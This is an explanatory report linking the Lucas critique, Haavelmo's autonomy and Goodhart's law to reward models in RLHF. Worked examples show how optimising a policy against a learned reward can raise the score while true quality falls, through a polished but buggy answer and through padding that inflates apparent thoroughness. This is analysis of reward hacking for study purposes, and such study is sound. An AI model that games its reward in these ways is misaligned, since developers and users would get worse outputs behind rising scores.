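# Reward models and the Lucas critique: why learned measures of human preference fail under optimisation, and whether structural models could do better

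## Reward models, and what economists mean by structural and reduced-form

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each output of an AI system. The score is meant to track how much people would prefer that output to others. Developers train the reward model on human judgements, then use it in their place, adjusting the AI system until its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It became a standard part of building chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

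The score is only a stand-in for human preference. Past some point, further optimisation raises the score while the outputs stop improving or get worse, a failure that researchers call overoptimisation. Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations fitted to past data could mislead about the effects of a new government policy. Many responded by trying to estimate "structural" models, built from things like tastes and technologies that a new policy would presumably not change. How far their experience applies to reward models depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and the two fields use some of the same terms differently.

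### From comparisons to a score

Work usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system produces outputs. For a language model, this is a probability for every possible output given a prompt. The reference policy produces two outputs for the same prompt, and an evaluator (a paid rater or a user) picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help writing to a professor about a late assignment. One output drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student just to say they were busy. The evaluator prefers the apology, and the pair goes into the data set with many others. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human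 Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that early work on language models in 2019 had people choose among four outputs at a time, and that later projects, starting with text summarisation, moved to two.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) is the score of output A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

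The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Economists also use this formula, which they call the logit model of discrete choice. Zeng and colleagues trace its early uses to experiments on perception and to studies of how city-dwellers choose between modes of transport. To derive it, suppose an evaluator perceives the worth of each output as its score plus a random error, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent draws from a bell-like distribution called the standard Gumbel, the chance of picking A is exactly what the formula gives. So a reward model already contains a utility function, at least formally.

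Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the formula. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the evaluator's choice. If the chosen output scores two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The comparisons do not fully determine the scores. Adding ten points to every output for a given prompt changes no gap and therefore no predicted choice, so developers who want unique scores have to fix one output's score by convention. This ambiguity is harmless because the added constant also drops out of the next step.

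### Optimising the policy against the score

Developers now train a new policy to score highly. If they asked for nothing else, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, however strange. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, they look for the π that maximises, for each prompt,

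(average of r(y) when π produces the output y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised, so a smaller β lets the new policy move further from π₀ to get a higher score.

This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give as

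π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is short. Call the right-hand side π\*. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)), and putting that into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

In a made-up example with three possible outputs, the reference policy produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

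| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (score 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Probability of B (score 1) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Probability of C (score 2) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.02 |

For β = 1, we multiply the reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 to get 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, then divide each by their sum, 2.15. Each one-point lead in score multiplies an output's relative odds by exp(1/β), which is under 3 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.25. An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, but a rare one can end up with most of the probability, as C does here.

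Real language models have far too many possible outputs to compute Z. Developers instead sample outputs, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). They are aiming for the closed-form solution, but the trained policy only roughly matches it. The optimal policy and the score determine each other up to a constant, so a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, inverts the formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The score is then implicit in the policy, as β times the log ratio of the new policy to the reference policy.

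### True value, judgement and score

This procedure involves three quantities that are easily confused. True value is how good an output is by the standard the designers care about. The evaluator's judgement is one person's assessment of that output, made with limited time and knowledge. The reward model's score is a statistical estimate built from a finite number of such judgements, usually pooled over many people who do not all agree. Lambert and colleagues say they chose the name "reward model" because the model is a target for optimisation, and they did not want to suggest that it represents human values accurately. One assumption they say the method inherited from older work on control problems is that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. That is often a safe assumption in a control problem, where the engineer can specify what counts as success, such as minimum energy use,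 but it has to be demonstrated for preferences over text.

The three outputs in the earlier example could be answers to a programming question. A is vague and useless, B is correct, and C is longer and more polished but contains a bug that makes it useless too, so their true values are 0, 1 and 0. The average true value then equals the probability of B, which is 0.30 under the reference policy, 0.38 at β = 1, 0.27 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 0.25. The average score rises at every step. Mild optimisation increases the average true value because it moves probability away from A, but stronger optimisation reduces it to below its starting value.

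Those numbers could have arisen in two ways. Evaluators may have seen many outputs like C and missed the bug, in which case the reward model predicts their judgement perfectly but the judgement is wrong. Or perhaps they would have caught the bug, but C was rare. If both outputs in each pair come from the reference policy, only 6 pairs in 100 compare B with C, and the reward model may have extrapolated from the general look of well-received answers. More comparisons would help only in the second case, so any account of why reward models fail has to distinguish the two.

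### Structural equations and their reduced forms

In economics, a "policy" is usually something a government does, such as a tax or a rule for setting interest rates. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) lists "policy", "model" and "learning" among the words that cause persistent confusion because their meanings differ between economics and reinforcement learning. From here on, "policy" alone means the AI system's rule for producing outputs, and "government policy" means the economists' sense.

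The distinction between structural and reduced-form relations comes from work in the 1940s and early 1950s, much of it at the Cowles Commission, a research group then based in Chicago. Its standard illustration was a market. Take wheat, with invented numbers, where P is the price, Q the quantity sold, Y the buyers' income and C the cost of fertiliser:

Demand: Q = 80 − 2P + Y

Supply: Q = 4P − C

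Each equation describes one group of people. The demand equation gives what buyers would purchase at any price, whatever the farmers are doing, and the supply equation does the same for farmers. These are the structural equations. Observers never see either group in isolation, though. They see the price and quantity at which the two agree, and setting the right-hand sides equal and solving gives

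P = (80 + Y + C) / 6

Q = (160 + 2Y − C) / 3

This pair of solved equations is the reduced form. It expresses what the market determines (price and quantity) in terms of what comes from outside it (income and fertiliser costs). With Y at 40 and C at 30, the price is 25 and the quantity is 70. A statistician with enough years of data could recover the reduced form without thinking about buyers or farmers, and it would fit very well. But the 6 in the price equation is the sum of the 2 from the demand equation and the 4 from the supply equation, so it doesn't describe how either group behaves.

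That matters when one side of the market changes. Suppose irrigation makes farmers twice as responsive to price, so that supply becomes Q = 8P − C. The price falls to 15 and the quantity rises to 90. The effect of an extra unit of income on the price drops from a sixth to a tenth, and both reduced-form equations are now wrong, but the demand equation still holds. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, made this argument for systems of any size. Replacing one structural equation generally changes the whole solved-out system, while the remaining structural equations still hold.

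He called the property that the demand equation has here "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch, and explained it with a car. Someone who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation may be all a driver needs, and on the day of the tests it might well predict speed better than a physicist could. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes, because it depends on everything else staying the same. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy because they describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the other parts.

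For Haavelmo, a relation is more autonomous the larger the set of possible structures in which it would still hold, and a relation derived by combining others can never be more autonomous than they are. He distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation with little autonomy can hold for decades if nothing disturbs it, so a long record of good fit is weak evidence about what an intervention would do.

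In one of Haavelmo's examples, a simple model adapted from Knut Wicksell, prices rise when banks hold the interest rate below a certain "normal" level and fall when they hold it above. Suppose that for some years the banks raise the rate whenever they lend more than they take in and lower it when they lend less. Prices and the interest rate will then rise and fall together. This pattern exists only because of the banks' habit and disappears when they drop it, so an official who concluded that raising the rate would raise prices would have the effect backwards. Haavelmo stated that no formal method can determine which of two equations is autonomous. He called choosing between them an art, which takes knowledge of the subject and realistic assumptions.

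### When the reduced form is enough

Reduced forms are sometimes enough, and Jacob Marschak worked out when in 1953. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) sets out the argument. If a government measure has been in force before, and the structure has not changed since, we can forecast its effect from what happened last time. A reduced form is also enough for forecasting the effects of ordinary changes in outside conditions. If income in the wheat market rises from 40 to 52, the reduced form correctly gives a price of 27 and a quantity of 78, and knowing the separate demand and supply equations would not improve the forecast.

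Marschak argued for structural models because they can predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. His example was a tax on a commodity that had never been taxed. If wheat is taxed at 12.5%, buyers pay 1.125 times what farmers receive. The old reduced form has no tax term, so it still predicts a price of 25 and a quantity of 70. Someone who knows the structural equations can put the higher price into the demand equation, leave the supply equation unchanged and solve again. Farmers then receive 24, buyers pay 27 and the quantity falls to 66. This forecast doesn't require data on past taxes, because past data show how buyers respond to prices and the tax affects them by changing the price they pay.

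Heckman stresses that this last link is as necessary as the equations. If a new tax varied at random in a market that had never had uncertainty, past responses to price might be a very poor guide to the tax's effects. Marschak also assumed straight-line equations, so a few observations were enough to determine the whole of each line. If the true relationships are curved, the structural forecast is just an extrapolation unless past prices covered the range into which the tax will push them.

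Marschak also saw that one seldom needs to know the whole structure. For example, one can work out how an externally imposed price change affects consumers' welfare from the demand curve alone, without knowing supply. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, turned this into what he calls Marschak's Maxim, which is to decide on the question first and then estimate only the combinations of parameters that the question requires and that the intervention doesn't change. This is much less ambitious than building a complete model of behaviour, and probably more realistic for reward models too.

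### Structural with respect to what

Leonid Hurwicz defined structure relative to a class of interventions, in a 1962 paper that Heckman regards as the clearest statement of the idea. A relation is structural for a given class if it stays the same under every intervention in that class. It can then be used to forecast the effects of those interventions, though it may fail for others. In the wheat example, the demand equation holds under irrigation and a wheat tax, but it would not hold after a campaign that persuaded people to give up bread. Haavelmo had made a similar point when he noted that any system of relations might itself follow from a more basic one.

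So the claim that a model is structural is incomplete until someone specifies the interventions. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, notes that the definition does not depend on particular functional forms or methods of estimation. A reward model is therefore not structural just because it uses a utility function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and a model without a utility function could still be structural.

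Economists have not always agreed on what stays fixed when an economic regime changes. In a discussion printed in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that what carries over from the old regime may be a parameter, and that the average value of y for a given x may change. A respondent in the same proceedings called this unclear and partly mistaken, since it is easy to find cases where the average of y given x stays fixed. The two positions are compatible, because whether such an average stays fixed depends on the mechanism behind it and on what changes. This matters directly for reward models because they estimate a very similar quantity, which is how often people choose one output over another, given the two outputs.

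In the Cowles years, "reduced form" meant the equations obtained by solving an explicit model, like the pair for wheat. Many economists now use it for almost any estimate made with little explicit theory, including the results of randomised experiments and their close substitutes. Heckman complains that its current meanings sometimes conflict. The meaning of "structural" has also shifted, towards any model with fully specified equations for preferences and constraints.

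The rest of this report uses both terms in close to their original sense, but does not require anyone to have written the structural equations first. A reduced-form relation is a relation among observed quantities that summarises a system at the time of observation and may change when someone intervenes on the system. A structural relation stays the same under a stated class of interventions. On these definitions, the amount of theory in a model does not determine whether it is structural. An estimate from a simple experiment can be structural for the intervention at hand, while an elaborate model of preferences may not be.

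## The Lucas critique: why a relation that fits the past can mislead about a new policy

In the wheat market, the reduced form failed because irrigation changed how farmers responded to price. A government can cause the same kind of failure without changing anyone's technology or tastes, because people adjust their behaviour to what they expect the government to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas turned this into a general objection to how economists were advising governments, now called the Lucas critique.

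### The practice Lucas attacked

By the early 1970s economists had built large statistical models of national economies and were using them to compare government policies. Lucas reduced the method to one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output and prices. x(t) is anything from outside the model, such as tax rates, and e(t) is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists wrote down a future path for x, ran the equation forward and compared the results with those for other paths.

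This works only if θ stays the same whatever path x takes, and Lucas thought economic theory gave every reason to doubt that. F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, and most of those decisions depend on what people expect to happen. Holding θ fixed while x starts to behave differently means assuming that people don't change their expectations about x.

His simplest example is consumption. Suppose households spend in proportion to their long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes. They respond cautiously to a pay rise because past rises have often been temporary. With one invented set of weights, they make 43% of the full adjustment in the first year, 66% by the second and 80% by the third, and an equation fitted to their behaviour describes this very well. If the government then announces an income supplement that households know is permanent,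 they make the whole adjustment at once, but the equation still predicts 43% in the first year. The forecast eventually catches up if the supplement is fixed, but if it grows every year, the percentage error may never disappear.

### Parameters that depend on the government's rule

Lucas proposed describing government policy as a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

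The numbers in λ describe the rule, such as how far the government cuts taxes when output falls, and η(t) is noise. A new government policy is a new value of λ. It changes the path of x, and it also changes how people respond, because θ now depends on λ. The standard method captured only the first effect. To include both, economists would have to estimate how θ varies with λ, which is much harder than estimating one fixed θ.

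Lucas described the whole essay as an elaboration of a single syllogism. In paraphrase:

1. The equations of an econometric model consist of the decision rules that are best for the people in the economy.
2. The best decision rule changes systematically when the things people need to forecast, such as prices or taxes, begin to behave differently.
3. So any change in government policy will systematically change the equations.

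The conclusion also depends on government policy affecting something that people try to forecast, which is usually true of taxes and inflation. The first premise is more open to dispute, since people who act from habit, or who never notice the new rule, may behave as before. The syllogism also doesn't establish how large the change will be, and it could be too small to matter, so much of the case depends on the examples.

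Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that most of the argument was implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and, earlier still, Frank Knight, and that founders of econometrics, including Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated his criticisms. Muth assumed that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. This assumption, called rational expectations, was especially useful because it lets an economist calculate how θ depends on λ instead of guessing.

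### A tax credit that firms expect to lose

An investment tax credit lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits in work that Lucas considered an example of the field at its best. They implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But when a government uses a credit to fight a recession, it wants firms to think the credit is temporary, so that they bring purchases forward.

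To see how much this matters, take a machine that costs 100 before any credit. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14% a year and a depreciation rate of 15%, so 85% of the machine is left after a year. The firm can sell what is left for whatever the same amount of new equipment would then cost, net of any credit. It keeps buying machines until the after-tax earnings from the last one only just cover the cost of holding it for a year:

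required earnings = 1.14 × (net price today) − 0.85 × (expected net price next year)

Without a credit, required earnings are 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both this year's and next year's price from 100 to 90, so required earnings fall to 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm still buys at 90, but next year's price returns to 100, so required earnings fall to 102.6 − 85 = 17.6. Lucas assumed a straight-line demand curve, so the capital firms want rises in proportion to the fall in required earnings.

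Expectations also affect investment in years without a credit. A firm that thinks one may be coming has a reason to wait, because equipment bought at full price will lose value once competitors can buy it at a discount.

| What firms expect | Required earnings without the credit | Required earnings with it | Fall | Relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once introduced, it stays for good | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
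| It lasts one year and never returns | 29.0 | 17.6 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| It lasts one year, after an average of five without it | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| It is on and off in alternate years | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 6.9 |

In general, the fall is the size of the credit multiplied by 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ), where r is the cost of capital, δ is the depreciation rate, q is the chance that a credit starts next year when there is none now, and p is the chance that an existing credit continues. For a permanent credit that nobody foresaw, p = 1 and q = 0, so the multiplier is r + δ, or 0.29. For a credit that is available in alternating years, p = 0 and q = 1, so the multiplier is 2 + r − δ, or 1.99. Dividing 1.99 by 0.29 gives Lucas's ratio of about 7. He considered q = 1/5 and p = 0 more realistic, which gives a ratio of 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5.

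These ratios are rough. Lucas assumed that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the ratios somewhat. The ratios also measure the effect of switching the credit on in an economy that is used to it coming and going, not the effect of first adopting such a system. Still, an error of this size could ruin a forecast, and here the standard method underestimated the effect of the government's policy. Hall and Jorgenson's equation would give the right answer for credits that firms believed to be permanent, so in Hurwicz's sense it could be structural for those credits but not for temporary ones.

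### Why steady inflation buys no extra output

The best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913 that linked faster wage growth to lower unemployment. Econometric models later included similar relations, and their simulations implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, points out that the early authors were more careful. When Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented a menu of inflation and unemployment rates in 1960, they warned that government policy over the next few years might shift it. By the late 1960s Friedman and Edmund Phelps were arguing that the trade-off existed only while inflation was higher than people expected.

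Lucas showed how such a trade-off could arise among people who were making no avoidable mistakes. Imagine a baker who can sell bread for 4% more than she expected. If bread has become more valuable relative to other things, she should bake more. If all prices have risen by 4%, she has no reason to, but she sees her own price before she learns about the others. From experience she knows that the general price level differs from what people expected with variance σ², and that the price of bread relative to everything else varies with variance τ². When both are normally distributed and independent, her best estimate is that a fraction

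τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise is a relative price rise. If σ is 1 percentage point and τ is 3, the fraction is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. She treats 3.6 points of the 4% as a reason to bake more.

Every supplier reasons in this way. Relative price changes cancel out across the whole economy, since bread can only become dearer relative to other goods if they become cheaper relative to bread. A surprise in the general price level doesn't cancel out, and suppliers on average mistake nine-tenths of it for good news about their own product. If each raises output by b% for every 1% that its relative price seems to have risen, then

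output above trend = b × τ²/(σ² + τ²) × (price level − expected price level)

The slope of the trade-off therefore depends on suppliers, through b, and on how erratic general prices have been. Suppliers learn to ignore price changes when most of them are just inflation, so with τ still at 3, raising σ from 1 to 3 reduces the fraction from 0.9 to 0.5, and raising it to 9 reduces it to 0.1.

Suppose b and σ are both 1, and inflation varies randomly around an average of 2% that everyone knows. Then output above trend equals 0.9 × (inflation − 2). A statistician will find that each extra point of inflation goes with 0.9% more output, and this relation may hold for decades. An official who treats it as a trade-off might aim for 6% inflation and expect output to be 3.6% above trend every year. Output will rise as long as suppliers keep expecting 2%. Once they understand that inflation averages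 6%, the relation becomes 0.9 × (inflation − 6) and output returns to trend on average. If inflation also becomes more erratic at the higher rate, the slope will fall too. Only b and τ² stay the same. In Lucas's notation, λ contains the average and variance of inflation, and θ contains the intercept and slope that depend on them.

Economists had tried to test for a permanent trade-off by including past inflation in their equations and adding up the coefficients. Lucas thought such tests were irrelevant. Suppose that 60% of each year's inflation carries over into the next. Suppliers then take last year's rate into account, and the fitted equation for output has a coefficient of 0.9 on this year's inflation and −0.54 on last year's. An extra point of inflation every year would not permanently raise output, although the coefficients' sum of 0.36 seems to suggest a gain of 0.36%, because the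 equation's constant would fall by the same amount. Vansteenberghe credits Thomas Sargent with showing in 1971 that such tests assumed a particular account of how people form expectations.

In *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), Lucas found some evidence that the slope does depend on the regime. He used data for 18 countries between 1951 and 1967 to estimate how much of an unexpected rise in total spending showed up as real output within the year. The fraction was 0.91 in the United States but only 0.011 in Argentina and 0.022 in Paraguay, where spending was far more volatile. Lucas remarked that a trade-off like the American one was favourable "as long as it remains unused". But the result depends almost entirely on these two unusual countries, and the other sixteen fit the theory much less well. Spending was more than three times as variable in Canada as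 in Sweden, yet the estimated fraction was 0.76 in Canada and 0.29 in Sweden, the opposite of what the theory predicts if nothing else differs between them.

### Why good fit and good forecasts are no evidence

Lucas accepted that the big econometric models forecast well over short periods, and he expected them to improve. Under the standard theory, the same fixed θ underlies both these forecasts and simulations of new policies, so success at forecasting would be a good reason to trust the simulations. If θ depends on λ, this inference fails, because data from a period with one rule can only be used to estimate the θ that goes with that rule.

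Lucas said explicitly that his criticism would hold even if the models' estimates matched the true structure of the economy, because that structure would be different after the policy changed. The statistician's equation for inflation and output was exactly right about the economy before the change, and unlimited data from that period would only confirm it. Lucas therefore held that comparisons of alternative policy rules using the existing models were invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

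Suppose one equation sets output above trend equal to 0.9 × (inflation − 2), and another sets it equal to 0.9 × (inflation − expected inflation). As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the two make identical predictions and errors, so no test of fit can distinguish them. If inflation is steady at 6% and fully expected, the first predicts a permanent boom and the second predicts output at trend. In 1976, Sargent gave what Vansteenberghe regards as the sharpest statement of this problem, using two reduced forms that fit equally well and differ only in which one still holds after the policy rule changes. Data from several regimes might distinguish the two equations, which is why Lucas looked at so many countries.

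### Why an announced rule is easier to predict

Lucas thought economists could still forecast how people would respond to a new government policy when both had the same understanding of what people needed to predict. In the tax credit example, firms chose their response using the known chances of the credit starting and stopping, so an economist who also knew those chances could calculate the response. A government that announces a clear rule and sticks to it creates this shared understanding.

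If officials instead make a series of unexplained decisions, people will discover the new pattern slowly, and at first may notice only that things have become less predictable. Lucas saw no way to forecast how θ would move in the meantime. He had the same worry about the American investment credit of 1962, because estimating its effects properly would require economists to infer what rule firms thought the government was following, which might be impossible for a new credit. He concluded that officials who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that economists have no scientific way of evaluating case-by-case judgement in advance, but did not claim to have shown that fixed rules work better.

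*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, a 2024 paper on forecasting the effects of government policies, holds that the critique applies when an intervention leads people to change their decision rules, but not when they see it as ordinary variation within the existing regime. A central bank that moves interest rates slightly more than usual may therefore be able to use past responses to predict the effects, at least until people suspect that its aims have changed.

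*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique as a claim about which machine-learning models will still predict well under a new rule. It adds that people who look ahead respond to the whole future course of that rule. A forecaster could handle the wheat tax by changing one equation and keeping the other, but predicting forward-looking behaviour means working it out again under the new rule, which requires a theory of people's choices as well as data on them.

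### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often mention the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his memoir, *Whither Now?*, describes the background. In 1970 he found that the amount of money in Britain had a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as an argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it control money through interest rates alone. The reform came in 1971, and over the next two years broad money, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation implied. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thought much of the growth was due to the reform itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates.

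The relation for a narrower measure of money held up. Other developed countries had similar breakdowns, and the worst was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart therefore proposed a law that any regularity officials observe in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern reworded it in 1997 into the more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

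Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls his original remark a throwaway line based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. He nevertheless considers the law rather more general than the critique. It covers people changing their behaviour in response to a new form of control, as Lucas described, but also authorities changing their own behaviour, or overlooking manipulation, so that they can claim to have met a target. The Lucas critique doesn't require a target. The firms that delay buying machines are not trying to influence any statistic, and the baker is only trying to work out what her bread is worth.

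Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, is that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions people care about, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In one American schooling experiment, outside contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught them the answers to questions on the final test. The scores were then a poor measure of what the pupils had learned, and the teaching had suffered as well. Campbell was concerned with figures that stop measuring what they used to, whereas in the Lucas critique the inflation and output figures can be perfectly accurate while the relation between them changes.

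According to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, all three ideas were specific at first and later acquired broader meanings. The narrower versions are useful for thinking about reward models. Lucas's argument requires people to change their behaviour because their expectations have changed. The polished answer with a hidden bug can mislead a reward model even if every evaluator judges exactly as before, so that failure needs another explanation.

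Where people do respond and the modeller knows their incentives, the modeller can sometimes correct for manipulation in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data and then applies it to people who can alter their data with a known amount of effort. Suppose each unit of some characteristic adds 2 points to a person's score, and inflating it by a units takes effort equivalent to 2a² points. The best choice is to inflate it by half a unit, which adds 1 point for effort worth 0.5 points. Everyone does this, so the statistician can restore accurate predictions by subtracting 1 point from every score. People must still inflate their data, because anyone who stopped would now score a point too low. The statistician also needs to know how much effort manipulation takes. If it is easier to exaggerate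 a large figure than a small one by the same amount, as may be true of company accounts, subtracting a constant is not enough and the statistician must also change the weights in the formula.

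## In what sense a reward model is a reduced-form relation

A reward model can fail without any change in people's expectations, because the outputs it scores come from a different policy after optimisation. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward model estimates how favourably evaluators would judge an output on average, given what is visible in the output.
2. That average depends on how visible features and hidden quality go together in the reference policy's outputs.
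3. Optimising a policy against the reward model changes how they go together.
4. So the estimate does not stay correct when developers use it as a target.

If this is right, a reward model is a reduced-form relation with respect to one intervention, optimisation against the model. It could still be structural for a milder use, such as ranking more outputs from the reference policy.

The first premise roughly describes how developers train these models, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes them similarly, as predictors of human judgement. Strictly speaking, the Bradley–Terry formula gives gaps between scores, not average judgements, but an ordinary regression has the same weakness and simpler arithmetic. The second and third premises are more open to doubt.

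### A made-up example: padding

Let q be the quality of an answer, which nobody can see at a glance. Among the reference policy's answers, q averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Evaluators look everything up, so their judgement equals q. The reward model can detect only a visible feature f, which we can think of as how thorough the answer looks:

f = q + n

Here n is whatever makes an answer look thorough without making it better, such as extra length or headings. It averages 0, has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to q. Both n and q are normally distributed. The best guess of q is f multiplied by the share of f's variance that comes from q, which is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so an answer with f = 2 has an expected quality of 1.6. This formula is exact for the reference policy's answers, and more data from that policy would only confirm it.

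Now suppose optimisation produces a policy that pads every answer, which raises f by 2 and leaves q unchanged. The average score rises by 1.6. Or suppose the new policy pads some answers heavily and makes others very short, so that n still averages 0 but its variance rises to 4. The correct slope then falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

| | Average f | Variance of f | Best guess of q | Best guess when f = 2 |
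|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.25 | 0.8f | 1.6 |
| Every answer padded by 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.8(f − 2) | 0 |
| Variance of n raised to 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.2f | 0.4 |
| Both changes | 2 | 5 | 0.2(f − 2) | 0 |

Uniform padding adds 1.6 to the score of every padded answer, so the reward model ranks padded answers against each other as well as before. It makes errors when it compares a padded answer with an unpadded one, and that comparison pushes the policy towards padding. Anyone who knew about the padding could correct for it by subtracting a constant, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician did.

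Uneven padding does more harm because it destroys information. When the variance of n is 4, the old formula's mean squared error rises from 0.2 to 2.6. Guessing 0 for every answer would give an error of 1, so the old formula is now worse than ignoring f. Even the corrected formula has an error of 0.8. The wrong slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged when the score uses a single feature, but the order can change when the score combines several, because some will have lost more of their meaning than others.

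Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a very similar set-up with people in place of a policy. The designer of a scoring rule observes a person's natural behaviour plus some gaming. For a search engine, the natural part is a website's actual relevance and the gaming is search-engine optimisation. People game more when the rule gives the data more weight, and some are better at it than others. In one illustration, the slope is 1 before anyone uses the data to make decisions, but a designer who keeps refitting the rule as people respond might end up at 0.7. As in the padding example, the slope falls because people game to different degrees; if everyone gamed equally, only the constant would change.

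The assumption that n is unrelated to q is generous. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same assumption in their simplest model of Goodhart's law, where the metric equals the goal plus random noise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* objected that a reward model may be a different function that happens to correlate with true value on ordinary outputs, rather than true value plus an error. In that case there may be no corrected slope to find, and the example understates the problem.

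### How the example maps onto Lucas's suppliers

The arithmetic is the same as for the baker who had to guess how much of a price surprise was good news about bread.

| Lucas's suppliers | Padding example |
|---|---|
| Surprise in a supplier's own price | Visible feature f |
| Change in relative price, with variance τ² | Hidden quality q, with variance 1 |
| Surprise in the general price level, with variance σ² | Padding n, with variance 0.25 |
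| Fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) | Slope 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Response b to an apparent rise in relative price | Score per unit of estimated quality, here 1 |
| Higher average inflation | Every answer padded by 2 |
| More erratic inflation | Variance of n raised to 4 |

The two cases differ in where the inference is made. In Lucas's example the suppliers make it, so the statistician's equation fails only once they learn that inflation has changed. In the padding example the reward model makes it and the evaluators report q, so the formula becomes wrong as soon as the policy starts padding, whether or not anyone notices.

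The arithmetic comes from Lucas, but the mechanism is closer to Haavelmo's older example, in which the banks' own habit made prices and interest rates rise together. Similarly, f predicts q only because of how the reference policy writes.

### When optimisation leaves the relation alone

The third premise fails for some kinds of optimisation. Suppose developers draw many answers from the reference policy and keep those with f close to 2. The answers they keep have an average quality of 1.6, as the formula predicts, because picking answers by f cannot change the average q at a given f.

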